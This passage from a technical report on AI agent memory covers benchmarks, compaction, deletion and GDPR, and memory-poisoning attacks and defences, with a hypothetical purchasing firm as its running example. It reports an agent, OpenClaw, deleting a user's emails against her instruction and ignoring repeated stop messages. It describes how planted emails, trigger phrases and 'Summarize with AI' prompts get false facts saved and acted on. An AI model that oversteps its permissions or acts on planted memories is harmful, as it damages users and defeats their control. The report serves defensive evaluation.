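| Zep | 87% | about $7 |

Most of Pi's lead came from photo captions that only the coding agents could read. On the 88 questions that didn't depend on photos, Pi scored 100% and the full history 99%, so they differed mainly in price. Peng ran each combination once, on a single conversation, so gaps of a few points could easily disappear in a second run.

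In the same test, a fact store helped a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 78% with Mem0, 74% with the full history and 63% with Pi. It scored under 30% with the other two coding agents because it often answered without opening the file. The model that writes the memory also limits how well another model can answer from it. Using Zep, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87% with a graph it had built itself, but only 45% with one that GPT-4o-mini had built. A firm that saves money by extracting facts with a cheap model may therefore still get poor answers from that memory after it upgrades the agent.

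Peng estimated that Mem0 would need 372 to 596 questions about the same history to pay for itself, depending on the model, far more than Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's figure of ten. Differences in set-up explain much of the gap. Peng used the same model to extract facts and answer questions, extracted the facts one message at a time, and used a conversation short enough to reread cheaply. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used a cheaper model for extraction, processed messages in batches and had much longer histories. Both figures depend on quantities that a firm can measure for its own agent, so neither is a general rule.

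He et al. ran the broadest comparison, covering eleven memory systems, three models and three benchmarks. Their baseline cuts the raw history into chunks and retrieves the ones most similar to the question, in up to two rounds. The memory systems beat it in only nine of 99 comparisons, and never by more than 3.9 points. One cause was lost information. Memory-R2 kept 72.6% of a sample of facts fully intact. But MemoryOS kept 98.4% intact and still scored 7.6 to 10 points below the baseline on LongMemEval. When a memory system rewrites the history, it can split a fact across several notes or change its wording, which makes the fact harder to find even though nothing is missing.

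Accuracy on LongMemEval rose by 3 to 9 points when He and colleagues let three of the systems search the raw history as well as their own memory. The purchasing firm should therefore keep the raw history even if it buys a memory product.

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including records of agents' work. An agent that searched raw text files had the best average rank, 3.67, followed by using the full history, at 4.00. On LoCoMo, however, the file-searching agent scored 45.0, against 61.5 for the full history. On tasks where the agent had to act rather than answer questions, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

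Developers of memory systems report much better results. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval for its own system and 71.2% for Zep, with little variation among eight underlying models. The 95.6% is well above the 82.4% that GPT-5-mini scored with the full history, but the developers chose the configuration and the comparison. Full-history scores on the same test range from 48.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 84.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so a memory system's score means little unless the same model has also been tested without the system.

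Speed is a stronger argument for dedicated memory. *Agent Memory* (2026) found that most such systems matched or beat the full history on a version of LongMemEval, and that Mem0 took under 0.1 seconds per query while the full history took about 38 seconds. These times don't include building the memory. *ZenBrain* (2026) reports that its system used about 110 times fewer input tokens than the full history, but its accuracy was 47.7% compared with 52.2%. That saving could be worth the 4.5-point loss in a chat assistant that answers thousands of users a minute, but it matters less for an agent that handles 100 invoices a week.

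At the purchasing firm, the full history soon becomes too long for a model to read at once. If each of 100 weekly runs produces 10,000 tokens, the log grows by a million tokens a week, about as much as many current models can take in at one time. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests agents on work histories of more than 100 million tokens, and there too a coding agent that handles files did better than a retrieval system by the same developers. A short file of standing notes plus a searchable log is probably the best starting point for the firm, because it costs little to build and a clerk can read all of it. The firm can add a fact store later if searches are too slow or miss too much.

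### What a summary leaves out

Compaction affects even an agent with no long-term memory, because one long task can fill the context. The agent's software then has the model summarise the work so far and replaces the earlier text with the summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent continues without it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, as Fortune reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows her sending four messages in three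 minutes, the last being "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing delete commands.

Yue said that the larger inbox had triggered compaction and that the agent "lost my original instruction". This is plausible, but she was not sure it was the whole cause. She had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later ones.

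When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, the agent said yes (Futurism's *Safety Last*). Its answer is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just put the instruction back into its context. The extent of the damage is also unclear. A speaker at an industry conference said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails.

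Repeated compaction makes such a loss more likely. Suppose each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given instruction, independently of the others. After n compactions the chance that it survives is

```
0.95^n        n = 1: 95%        n = 4: 81%        n = 8: 66%
```

A small inbox doesn't trigger compaction, so testing on one can't show whether compaction makes the agent lose early instructions. The purchasing firm should test its agent on a month-end backlog large enough to force several compactions, then check whether the agent still follows an instruction given at the start.

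Summaries lose details as well as instructions. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on general recall. Summaries did well in Mishra and Mishra's test, where the agent had to track a few changing facts, because each rewrite tended to keep the latest value. They did badly in the GrepMem test, which asked about single entries among thousands. A summary might therefore record that Halden's invoice is on hold but leave out the invoice number.

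The agent's software can reduce these losses by copying the user's instructions word for word into each new context, as GrepMem does with the original task, and by keeping the full log searchable. It also needs to copy any instruction that the clerk adds halfway through the task. But the model may fail to follow an instruction even when every summary preserves it. Yue's request required only permission to read mail. If the agent had been given a read-only token, the mail system would have refused every deletion.

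## Deciding who owns a memory, how long it lasts and how it is deleted

The purchasing agent's log and notes soon contain things that nobody chose to keep, such as a supplier's confidential discount or the reason a sales manager is on sick leave. The firm has to decide who may use each item, when it expires and how to remove it.

### What the software stores without a request

ChatGPT creates most of its memories without an explicit request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from users who had requested copies of their data and donated them for research. Users had explicitly requested only 84 of the entries, or 4%.

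To get this figure, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". This search would have missed requests phrased differently, so 96% may be slightly too high. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same result in a larger count, 95.4% of 7,051 updates.

About 28% of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained especially sensitive kinds, most often health information. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless a user asked. These two percentages are rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time. Most entries (84%) came directly from what users had said, so invention was not the main problem.

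A business agent can collect information the same way if its software lets the model choose what to save. The clerk may never learn that the agent has saved a note about the sales manager's illness, and the sales manager won't either. The firm therefore can't rely on users to control the memory and needs rules that apply whenever the software saves something.

### What to record with each item

Ding and colleagues describe a stored item by six properties: authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. Their record combines these with the information itself and a time. For Lindqvist Labels, which really did change banks, the full record might be:

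| Field | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What is the information? | Lindqvist changed banks in June. The current account is in finance's list |
| Authority | What permits it to influence an action? | Finance's confirmation 0612, which permits looking up the new account but no payment |
| Scope | Who may use it, and for what? | Purchasing and finance, for Lindqvist's invoices |
| Mutability | How may it change? | Only a newer change that finance has confirmed can replace it, and the old version stays on file |
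| Provenance | Where did it come from? | Lindqvist's email of 3 June, finance's phone call of 4 June, the agent's note of the same day |
| Recoverability | What did it lead to? | Payment drafts 3310 and 3468 |
| Actionability | What kind of item is it? | Evidence (other kinds are preferences, policies, skills and commitments to act) |
| Time | When did it enter the memory? | 4 June, 14:20 |
| Expiry | When should it go? | When Lindqvist stops supplying the firm |

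The expiry line is an addition to the survey's record.

The agent's note about Halden's new account contained a value but none of the other fields. Filling them in would have exposed the problem, because the provenance was an email from outside the firm and the authority field would have been empty. As with the clerk's identity, the agent's software should fill in these fields from its own records, not from anything the model writes.

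The rule for changes also needs testing. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them help build. MemClaw detected contradictions and marked the older item as out of date. But it rejected near-duplicates first, so it could discard a correction before checking it for contradictions. A correction to the note about Lindqvist's account could be lost this way, because the two versions differ only in four digits.

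### Five rules for changing and using items

Ding and colleagues also name five invariants, which are rules that should hold whatever happens to an item:

| Invariant | What it requires | A violation at the purchasing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | An item influences actions only under a permission still in force, and permissions never widen silently | Finance allows freight surcharges until July, and the agent accepts one in August because of its old note |
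| Scope non-expansion | No change to an item silently lets more people or tasks use it | The agent copies a confidential discount into a supplier summary that all 500 employees can search |
| Provenance preservation | A summary keeps enough about its sources for someone to check it | A monthly summary gives Halden's new account but omits that it came from an email |
| Deletion propagation | Deleting an item also removes everything derived from it | A clerk deletes a contact's phone number, but it survives in a summary |
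| Rollback traceability | Every action points back to the items behind it | Finance learns that the Halden note was false but can't tell which payments it influenced |

Researchers have studied forgetting and rollback far less than retrieval. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 dealt with retrieving stored items, 66 with forgetting them and 27 with rollback. The exact counts depend on the survey's search and classification methods.

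### Why a remembered approval is not a live one

Suppose finance tells the agent in May that it can accept freight surcharges of up to 5%, and the agent saves this. The note will remain an accurate record of what finance said in May, but finance might withdraw the permission in July, or might have meant it for only one shipment. If the agent treats the note as permission, finance can't reliably withdraw that permission without finding and correcting every copy of the note.

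Saving the withdrawal as a second note doesn't solve this. Ding and colleagues cite research in which agents recalled a user's earlier correction but still violated it most of the time. The policy check outside the model should therefore ignore any memory of approvals and look up the approval in finance's own system. The agent can keep the approval's reference number to make this easier.

A simple way to detect an outdated permission is to use a counter, which the survey calls a permission epoch. For example, the counter for surcharges might be 4 in May and rise to 5 when finance withdraws the permission. If the agent then proposes a surcharge under number 4, it fails the check, however convincing the agent's explanation is.

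Ding and colleagues built a pilot test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP), to see whether memory systems keep this kind of information. The test feeds a system a series of events, such as a restart, a withdrawn permission or a deletion request, and then asks neutral questions about the result. Fixed rules do the scoring, without a model as judge. Over nine series of events, the scores were:

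| System | Duties carried out, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| A reference program with the rules built in | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Stored text, with any of three ways to retrieve it | 7 | 40 |
| An imitation of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0's own software | 3 | 36 |

The test scores duties separately because a system with no memory leaks nothing. The systems that stored text could usually report that someone had deleted a value, but not which permission was current or which actions needed undoing.

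The test's design largely explains this result. A store with no field for a permission counter can't return one, and the reference program applied the test's own rules. Ding and colleagues did not run the most useful comparison, which would add the missing fields to a fact store and repeat the test. They also used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in the main test. The pilot is a good checklist for questioning a vendor, but it doesn't rank products.

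### What an agent may still use when it returns

A note can also go out of date without anyone withdrawing it. Suppose the agent has saved "send questions about Lindqvist's deliveries to the Ghent warehouse", and the firm then closes the warehouse. The closure announcement doesn't mention Lindqvist, so nothing marks the note as wrong.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for agents that return to a task after others have changed it. When an agent leaves, the software saves a snapshot of the information it had. When the agent returns, the software compares the snapshot with all later events and removes items that an event explicitly replaced or revoked. The software then scans broadly for events that might undermine an item indirectly and uses a stricter check to decide each case.

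The remaining items must be authorised for this agent, still valid, relevant to the task and traceable to a source. The agent receives a limited selection of these items that covers its unfinished work. If the selection can't cover that work, the software blocks the return or starts the agent from scratch.

In tests where one agent left and four teammates changed the shared plan, TRACE's benefit depended on the kind of change. On a set of conflicts that spread through the team, TRACE kept 93–98% of the valid information and rejected 98–99% of the outdated information. An agent that restarted with an empty memory kept neither kind. When a change only implied that an item was out of date, as with the warehouse, one Qwen model reached 52% accuracy with TRACE, compared with 30% with the best alternative in the main comparison.

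TRACE had no consistent advantage when updates named what they replaced, because an ordinary store could already handle them. On a smaller set of the implied changes, CUPMem, which revises its memory at every write, scored 81% against TRACE's 59% but used four times as many tokens. The purchasing firm can get much of the benefit simply by recording explicitly what each update replaces. An accuracy of 52%, or even 81%, is too low for anything that affects a payment.

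### Separating users, teams and companies

A memory that several people share needs access controls, because search ranks items by relevance without checking who may read them. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested a store that held several organisations' documents. Without an access filter, 98–100% of probes retrieved another organisation's data. With a filter based on each user's attributes, such as team and role, the leakage stopped.

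Each group can instead have a separate store, so that a forgotten filter can't expose another group's data. But the cost grows with the number of groups, and someone has to maintain each store. Arceo and Narsing, who work for Red Hat, favour a shared store with filters. Their guarantee depends on every item having the right owner's label from the start.

The timing of the filter also matters, because filtering after the search can remove every result even when the team has useful notes. Suppose 50 teams have equally many notes on similar subjects, and a search returns the 20 best matches. On average, only 0.4 of those matches belong to the clerk's team, so the agent often finds nothing. Filtering during the search avoids this, but not every database supports it.

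A filter also has to cover every route to the data. In the MemClaw tests, the barrier between customer companies held, but an agent could fetch an item outside its team's scope if it had the item's identifier. The makers fixed the flaw during the study. A buyer can repeat the test by copying the identifier of a finance note and requesting that note with the purchasing agent's credentials.

The purchasing firm can reasonably insist on a store separate from those of the vendor's other customers, keep personnel matters in a second store, and use filters for the rest.

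Neither arrangement helps when someone loses access to a document that the agent has already summarised. Say the clerk moves to the sales department in September and can no longer open the contract folder. The agent's notes on those contracts are still in the clerk's own memory, under the clerk's own name, so a filter by owner lets them through. The software should instead record the sources of each note and check the clerk's current access to them at every retrieval:

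```
who may read a summary = who may read source 1 today
                         ∩ who may read source 2 today
                         ∩ ... for every source
```

If the clerk has lost access to one of a summary's five sources, the software should hide the summary and write a new one from the other four. Under this rule, almost nobody could read a summary of the whole company's contracts, which is a good reason to limit each summary to one folder or project.

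Sharing memory does make agents more useful. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, a partly shared memory raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9% to 65.5% and halved the number of messages they sent each other. But it also exposed information to someone who should not have seen it in 36.5% of cases, compared with 10.1% when each user's memory was private. Privacy instructions in the prompt did not eliminate the leaks.

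Private memory can leak too, through its owner's agent. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who controls one of an agent's tools. The tool returns text that leads the agent to search its user's memory and include the results in its next call to that tool. The memory store's checks all pass because the agent is again a confused deputy, using its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. The firm therefore has to restrict which tools the agent can call after it has read private notes.

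### One deletion request

Suppose Jonas Berg, Lindqvist's account manager, wrote in May that he would be in hospital for two weeks and gave his private mobile number. In the autumn he asks the firm to delete both. By then the information may be in seven places:

| Place | What it may contain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Original email | The message, and its traces in the database's free space | Delete it and have the database overwrite the space |
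| Extracted fact | "Jonas Berg is in hospital until 20 May" | Delete every fact that lists the email as a source |
| Search index | The vectors for the email and the fact | Rebuild the index without them |
| Summary | "Lindqvist is slow in May because Jonas is ill" | Write it again from the remaining sources |
| Learned procedure | "If Lindqvist's invoice is late, call Jonas on his mobile" | Rewrite the procedure and test it again |
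| Log | The email as a tool result, and the model's replies about it | Redact those passages |
| Backup | Last night's copy of everything above | Let it expire, and repeat the deletion after any restore |

Information can survive deletion if even one row is left out. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only the original record had no measurable effect on what the summaries revealed. Rewriting the summary, deleting it, or replacing it with a redaction marker reduced the remaining information to zero.

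Search indexes are easy to overlook when deleting a memory because nobody reads them. Many indexes only mark a vector as deleted and leave it in the file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that software can reconstruct text from such vectors in about 31 milliseconds per record.

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured what survives deletion in these places. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, let a model write summaries and facts, and then deleted the messages that contained the secrets. An attacker with all the files and current encryption keys recovered 70 of the 71. Giving each item its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted messages still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied the secrets into other items. The researchers also found in the code of Mem0 version 2.2.1 that deleting a memory writes its old text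 into a history table.

The proposed remedy, Linera, computes the key of each derived item partly from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that item. Destroying the key of Jonas's email then makes every later note that drew on it unreadable, even in backups, without anyone having to find those notes. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. The method can't erase information that Jonas repeated in another email or that someone had already copied out of the system.

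It also deletes a great deal that has nothing to do with the request, because any item that merely might have drawn on the email goes too. The amount depends on how many messages lie behind each item:

```
share of derived items lost ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^f

p = share of messages deleted
f = number of messages behind each derived item

p = 1%, f = 4:     4% lost
p = 1%, f = 100:  63% lost
```

In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the derived items when the model had summarised whole sessions and reread earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it had extracted facts from four messages at a time. The firm can use this result without special encryption, since notes with few sources are easier to correct and delete.

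### What agents still reveal after a deletion

A failed deletion can also go unnoticed until someone questions the agent. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret, deleted the original record and asked one direct question. A small Qwen model revealed the secret in about two thirds of cases, and never when it had not been given the secret. This is hardly surprising, because the summary left in memory was a word-for-word copy. However, three models could usually rebuild a code even when only its separate parts remained in memory. Removing every summary that listed the deleted record as a source reduced recovery to zero, but the test had a perfect list of sources, which a real system may not have.

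Information can survive deletion when the remaining items together imply it, even if none of them states it. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 secrets written into long conversations, each accompanied by ordinary messages that together implied it. Jonas's illness might be implied in a similar way by an out-of-office reply, a colleague's note about covering for him and a receipt for a get-well card. After the message that stated each secret was deleted, a model given the related messages could still work out 85–99% of the secrets. After ten further deletions, which a model chose from 20 candidates, 39–76% could still be worked out, although deleting the right five would always have been enough to prevent this.

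The agents themselves answered far fewer of these questions, because their searches often missed part of the trail. An agent's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

Asking an agent in conversation to forget something is the least reliable way to delete it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests. To pass, a system had to have stored the information, remove it, resist simple attempts to extract it and keep everything else. No system passed more than two. That standard is strict, but four systems also failed most of the 100 deletion requests in another test, *HEAMS* (2026). Mem0 and HippoRAG succeeded on none, Letta on 19 and MilaMem on 47.

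The firm should therefore give staff a function that deletes stored items directly, and test it. For the test, the firm can invent a supplier contact with a unique phone number, let the agent work with the contact for a month and then delete the contact. Someone then searches the database files, logs and a restored backup for the number, and asks the agent for it in several ways. This test would find copies of the number but not a trail like Jonas's.

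### Erasure and retention duties

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for instance when it no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The organisation normally has a month to respond. The law protects data about people, not companies, so it covers Jonas's illness and mobile number but not Lindqvist's bank account, unless Lindqvist is one person trading under that name. The firm remains responsible if a vendor stores the agent's memory, so the contract with the vendor should let the firm find and delete individual items.

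Article 17 also has exceptions, including for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Germany's tax code, for example, generally requires businesses to keep invoices for eight years, and an invoice may well have Jonas's name on it.

These duties mostly concern different copies, so they conflict less than they seem to. The firm has to keep the invoice, but no tax law requires the agent to keep a summary of Jonas's emails. The firm can delete the agent's notes and store the invoice in an archive that the agent can't search.

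The log is harder to deal with because it is the largest collection of personal data the agent produces, yet a complete log is also the best protection against a memory that loses details. Finance will need it if a fraud like Halden's comes to light months later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that some systems can't lawfully or safely keep complete records, and suggests redacting individual fields, keeping records for a shorter time, or storing sensitive material separately and referring to it in the log. At the purchasing firm, the log could keep each tool call, its time and the approval behind it for as long as the payment records. The text of the emails could stay in the mail system, under that system's deletion rules, with only a reference in the log. After the firm deletes Jonas's email, the log would still show that the agent read a message from Lindqvist that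 day, but not that he was ill.

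## Protecting memory from planted content

A fraudster's email put the false account for Halden Packaging into the agent's memory. Security researchers call this memory poisoning: an outsider gets an agent's software to save false or hostile content in persistent memory. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context, but a planted note can misdirect a payment months after the agent read the email, without further action by the fraudster.

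### Storage, retrieval and use

Planted text goes through three stages before it does harm. The agent's software stores it, a later task retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The chance that it succeeds in one later task is a product:

```
P(success) = P(stored)
             × P(retrieved, if stored)
             × P(acted on, if retrieved)
```

Suppose the agent saves a note from 90% of emails like Halden's, a later invoice brings up half of those notes, and the model acts on 40% of the notes it receives. Then

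```
0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18
```

A researcher could accurately report a 90%, 40% or 18% success rate for this attack, depending on the stage measured. Published rates differ in this way, and two studies can use "attack success rate" for different stages.

The 18% covers only one later task, but the note gets another chance with every Halden invoice. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one of the next ten tasks goes wrong would be

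```
0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.4)^10) ≈ 0.80
```

An agent that ignores a note once will probably ignore it again, so the true figure would be lower. But the risk can still rise toward 90%, the chance that the agent saved the note, as the firm runs its agent more often.

### Early attacks

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory database, which an outsider could do only after breaking in. In MINJA, a 2025 attack, the attacker only had to talk to the agent, asking questions that led it to store misleading reasoning. That reasoning later influenced the agent's answers to other people.

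AgentPoison and MINJA are both suited to software that stores text word for word. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) retested them on A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, three memory systems that extract or rewrite information before saving it. AgentPoison had succeeded 43–72% of the time against a plain document store, but succeeded at most 31% of the time on A-Mem and 2% on the other two. MINJA succeeded at most 26% of the time on any of the three. When processing the planted text, these systems often dropped part of it or split it into separate notes.

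Wang and colleagues then designed an attack to survive the rewriting. The attacker might be anyone who can post in a Slack channel where coworkers share an assistant. The attacker plants a false statement tied to an unusual phrase, and a later question containing that phrase causes the assistant to retrieve the statement. The attack succeeded 77–95% of the time against agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini and already held 2,000 ordinary memories.

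These rates apply only to questions that contain the phrase. The attacker has to get that phrase into the victim's question, perhaps through a document that the agent is summarising. The researchers also planted the statements by talking to the agents directly, which a supplier who can only send email couldn't do.

### How planted text enters memory

A more realistic attacker can only edit content the agent will read. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on six models with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For false memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

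Part of this difference comes from the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories in set-ups that imitated Claude's or Gemini's. GPT-5.5 and Claude also stored false memories less often when a separate program decided what to keep. For preferences and beliefs, the rates were then 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude.

The researchers also tried some attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. Each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, which confirms that the weakness exists in real products. But the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so a new attack might succeed less often.

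Planted text can enter an agent's memory without containing a command to save it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes into memory: an explicit command, a standing instruction to keep useful facts, a compaction summary and a learned procedure. The researchers built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, and ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B.

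OpenClaw stored 8.3% of false facts stated plainly in the text, without any command, while Hermes, which has a more permissive rule about what to save, stored 64.5%. Repetition also helped the attacker, because a model writing a summary tends to treat a repeated claim as important. Repeated claims entered memory through compaction in 45.1% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.2% on Hermes. A fraudster who mentions Halden's new account in five emails may therefore succeed more often than one who mentions it once.

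### Whether the agent acts on it later

Relevance to the current request largely determines which planted memories are retrieved. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a model that selected memories for each new request retrieved 90–98% of the false ones when the request was on a related subject, and 3–18% when it was not. The note about Halden's account would therefore tend to appear when the agent is about to pay Halden.

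Once a false memory was in the context of a related agent task, the models acted on it in 60–89% of cases. The end-to-end rate for such tasks ranged from 3% to 66%, depending on the model. Multiplying the three stage rates for GPT-5.4 gives 79%, which is higher than any model's end-to-end rate. The reported end-to-end rates are a better guide than this product because the researchers tested storage separately from the later stages.

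MPBench shows how much a storage rate can overstate the effect of planted text on an agent's behaviour. Its "attack success rate" counts a case once the agent stores the planted text, and averaged 34% for OpenClaw and 67% for Hermes. A second rate measures the share of stored items that changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

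The gap is so wide because Hermes puts its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for its saved memory. Dash and colleagues used only one model and often supplied the hostile text as a labelled block instead of through a tool, so other setups could give different figures.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests the attacks closest to the Halden fraud. The attacker can only send email or calendar invitations. In one scenario, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail there. The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four smaller models, including GPT-5.4-mini. The agents stored about 98% of the planted items and acted on about 60%, though it is unclear from the description whether the 60% is of all items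 or only of those retrieved.

ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks as examples to learn from, was the least vulnerable of the five, with rates of 28–63%. But it followed 92% of ordinary prompt injections, which mostly failed against the other systems. A firm that chose its memory system by the first result alone could end up with a less secure agent.

MemoryDojo follows planted text through a longer series of tasks. Yang and colleagues added hostile text to one tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the text changed 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the text for each system, it changed 9–46%. MemoryDojo's "attack success rate" covers only the session in which the agent first reads the text, so it doesn't measure attacks that work through memory.

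Successful attacks were concentrated in a small share of the runs. With untuned planted text and the memory system Letta, 15.3% of later tasks went wrong, all within 16.7% of the runs. Agents that acted on planted text also saved new notes repeating it, so deleting the original note would leave copies behind.

A full memory weakened the attack in Yang and colleagues' tests. They loaded about 48 ordinary conversations before each run and mixed four kinds of work, and the planted text then changed at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore exaggerate the danger to an agent that has worked for a year. But 45% of runs with Memora, another system they tested, still contained at least one affected task. The unusual phrase used by Wang and colleagues still retrieved the false statement over 95% of the time when the memory held up to 7,000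 ordinary records.

A second, unrelated paper with the same title as theirs, Gao, Xia and colleagues' *MemPoison* (2026), is a benchmark of 1,227 cases on ten models. The hostile text arrives from a user, a tool or another agent, and the main rate counts only changes in later behaviour. The headline rates of all six studies look comparable, but they measure different things:

| Study | Who plants the text | What the rate measures | Rate |
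|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Whoever can edit a document the agent reads | Storage | Up to 99.8% |
| Dash and colleagues | Whoever controls a file, web page or message | Storage | 34% and 67% |
| Torres and colleagues | Whoever can send an email or invitation | Action, possibly only after retrieval | About 60% |
| Gao and colleagues | A user, a tool or another agent | A changed answer in a later task | 63% |
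| Wang and colleagues | Someone who talks to the agent | A changed answer when the question contains the phrase | 77–95% |
| Yang and colleagues | Whoever controls one tool result | Later tasks changed | 8–21%, or 9–46% after tuning |

### Attempts in real use

Companies have tried to plant text in the memories of AI assistants, mostly for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to influence an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one of these buttons opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

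All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software lets any website add such a button. For a purchasing department, this may be a more common problem than fraud, because a supplier could bias the agent's recommendations for years without sending a false invoice.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the text, or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour in Copilot that others had reported. Dash and colleagues also cite cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, but both were demonstrations by security researchers.

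Nobody has yet published a figure for how often planted text changes what a company's agent does in ordinary use, or how long the text stays in memory before someone notices. A company can at least look for attempts. Microsoft recommends searching mail and chat logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", and reviewing saved memories for entries that nobody recognises.

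### Screening what the agent saves

The most obvious defence is to check each item before the software stores it. Gao and colleagues compared 12 defences on the same cases, which makes their results easier to compare than those of separate studies. They divided the attacks into a single false item, a claim split across several harmless-looking items, and an item that does nothing until a particular task comes up. These are the shares of cases in which the attack changed the agent's later behaviour, for some of the defences:

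| Defence | Single false item | Split across items | Dormant item | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Check for consistency before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| A model judges each item before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Search favours reliable sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Several checks combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

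Checking content as it is saved has trouble catching a claim split across several messages, because the check examines each part separately. One email might mention that Halden has opened a second office, another that this office handles large invoices, and a third might give the office's bank account. None of these statements is suspicious by itself. When such fragments got past the checks and a search returned them together, they caused the wrong behaviour in 83.6% of cases.

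The loss of less than one percentage point in correct answers may understate the drawback for a purchasing agent. Lindqvist's genuine change of bank contradicted the old note as much as Halden's false one did, so a strict consistency check would hold both, and someone would have to find out which was genuine.

Telling the model not to save anything from documents is easier but less dependable. Pulipaka and colleagues found that simple instructions hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6% of false preferences and beliefs. Instructions they refined automatically against attacks cut this to 1.2%. When the attacker adapted to these instructions, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. The models could still save what users directly asked them to remember. But a ban on saving from documents won't work for an agent that has to learn from supplier mail.

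Existing detectors for prompt injection miss much of the planted text, because a false fact doesn't have to look like an instruction. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that had obvious signs, such as commands, and 43% of those that had none. Overall it caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. If the purchasing agent reads 1,000 messages a week and one is hostile, PromptArmor would raise about ten false alarms and miss the hostile message about a third of the time. Another detector, DataFilter, wrongly flagged 53% of harmless texts.

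Wording made an even bigger difference in a test by Torres and colleagues. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, detected 85% of planted emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely stated false facts. Halden's covering note also politely stated false facts.

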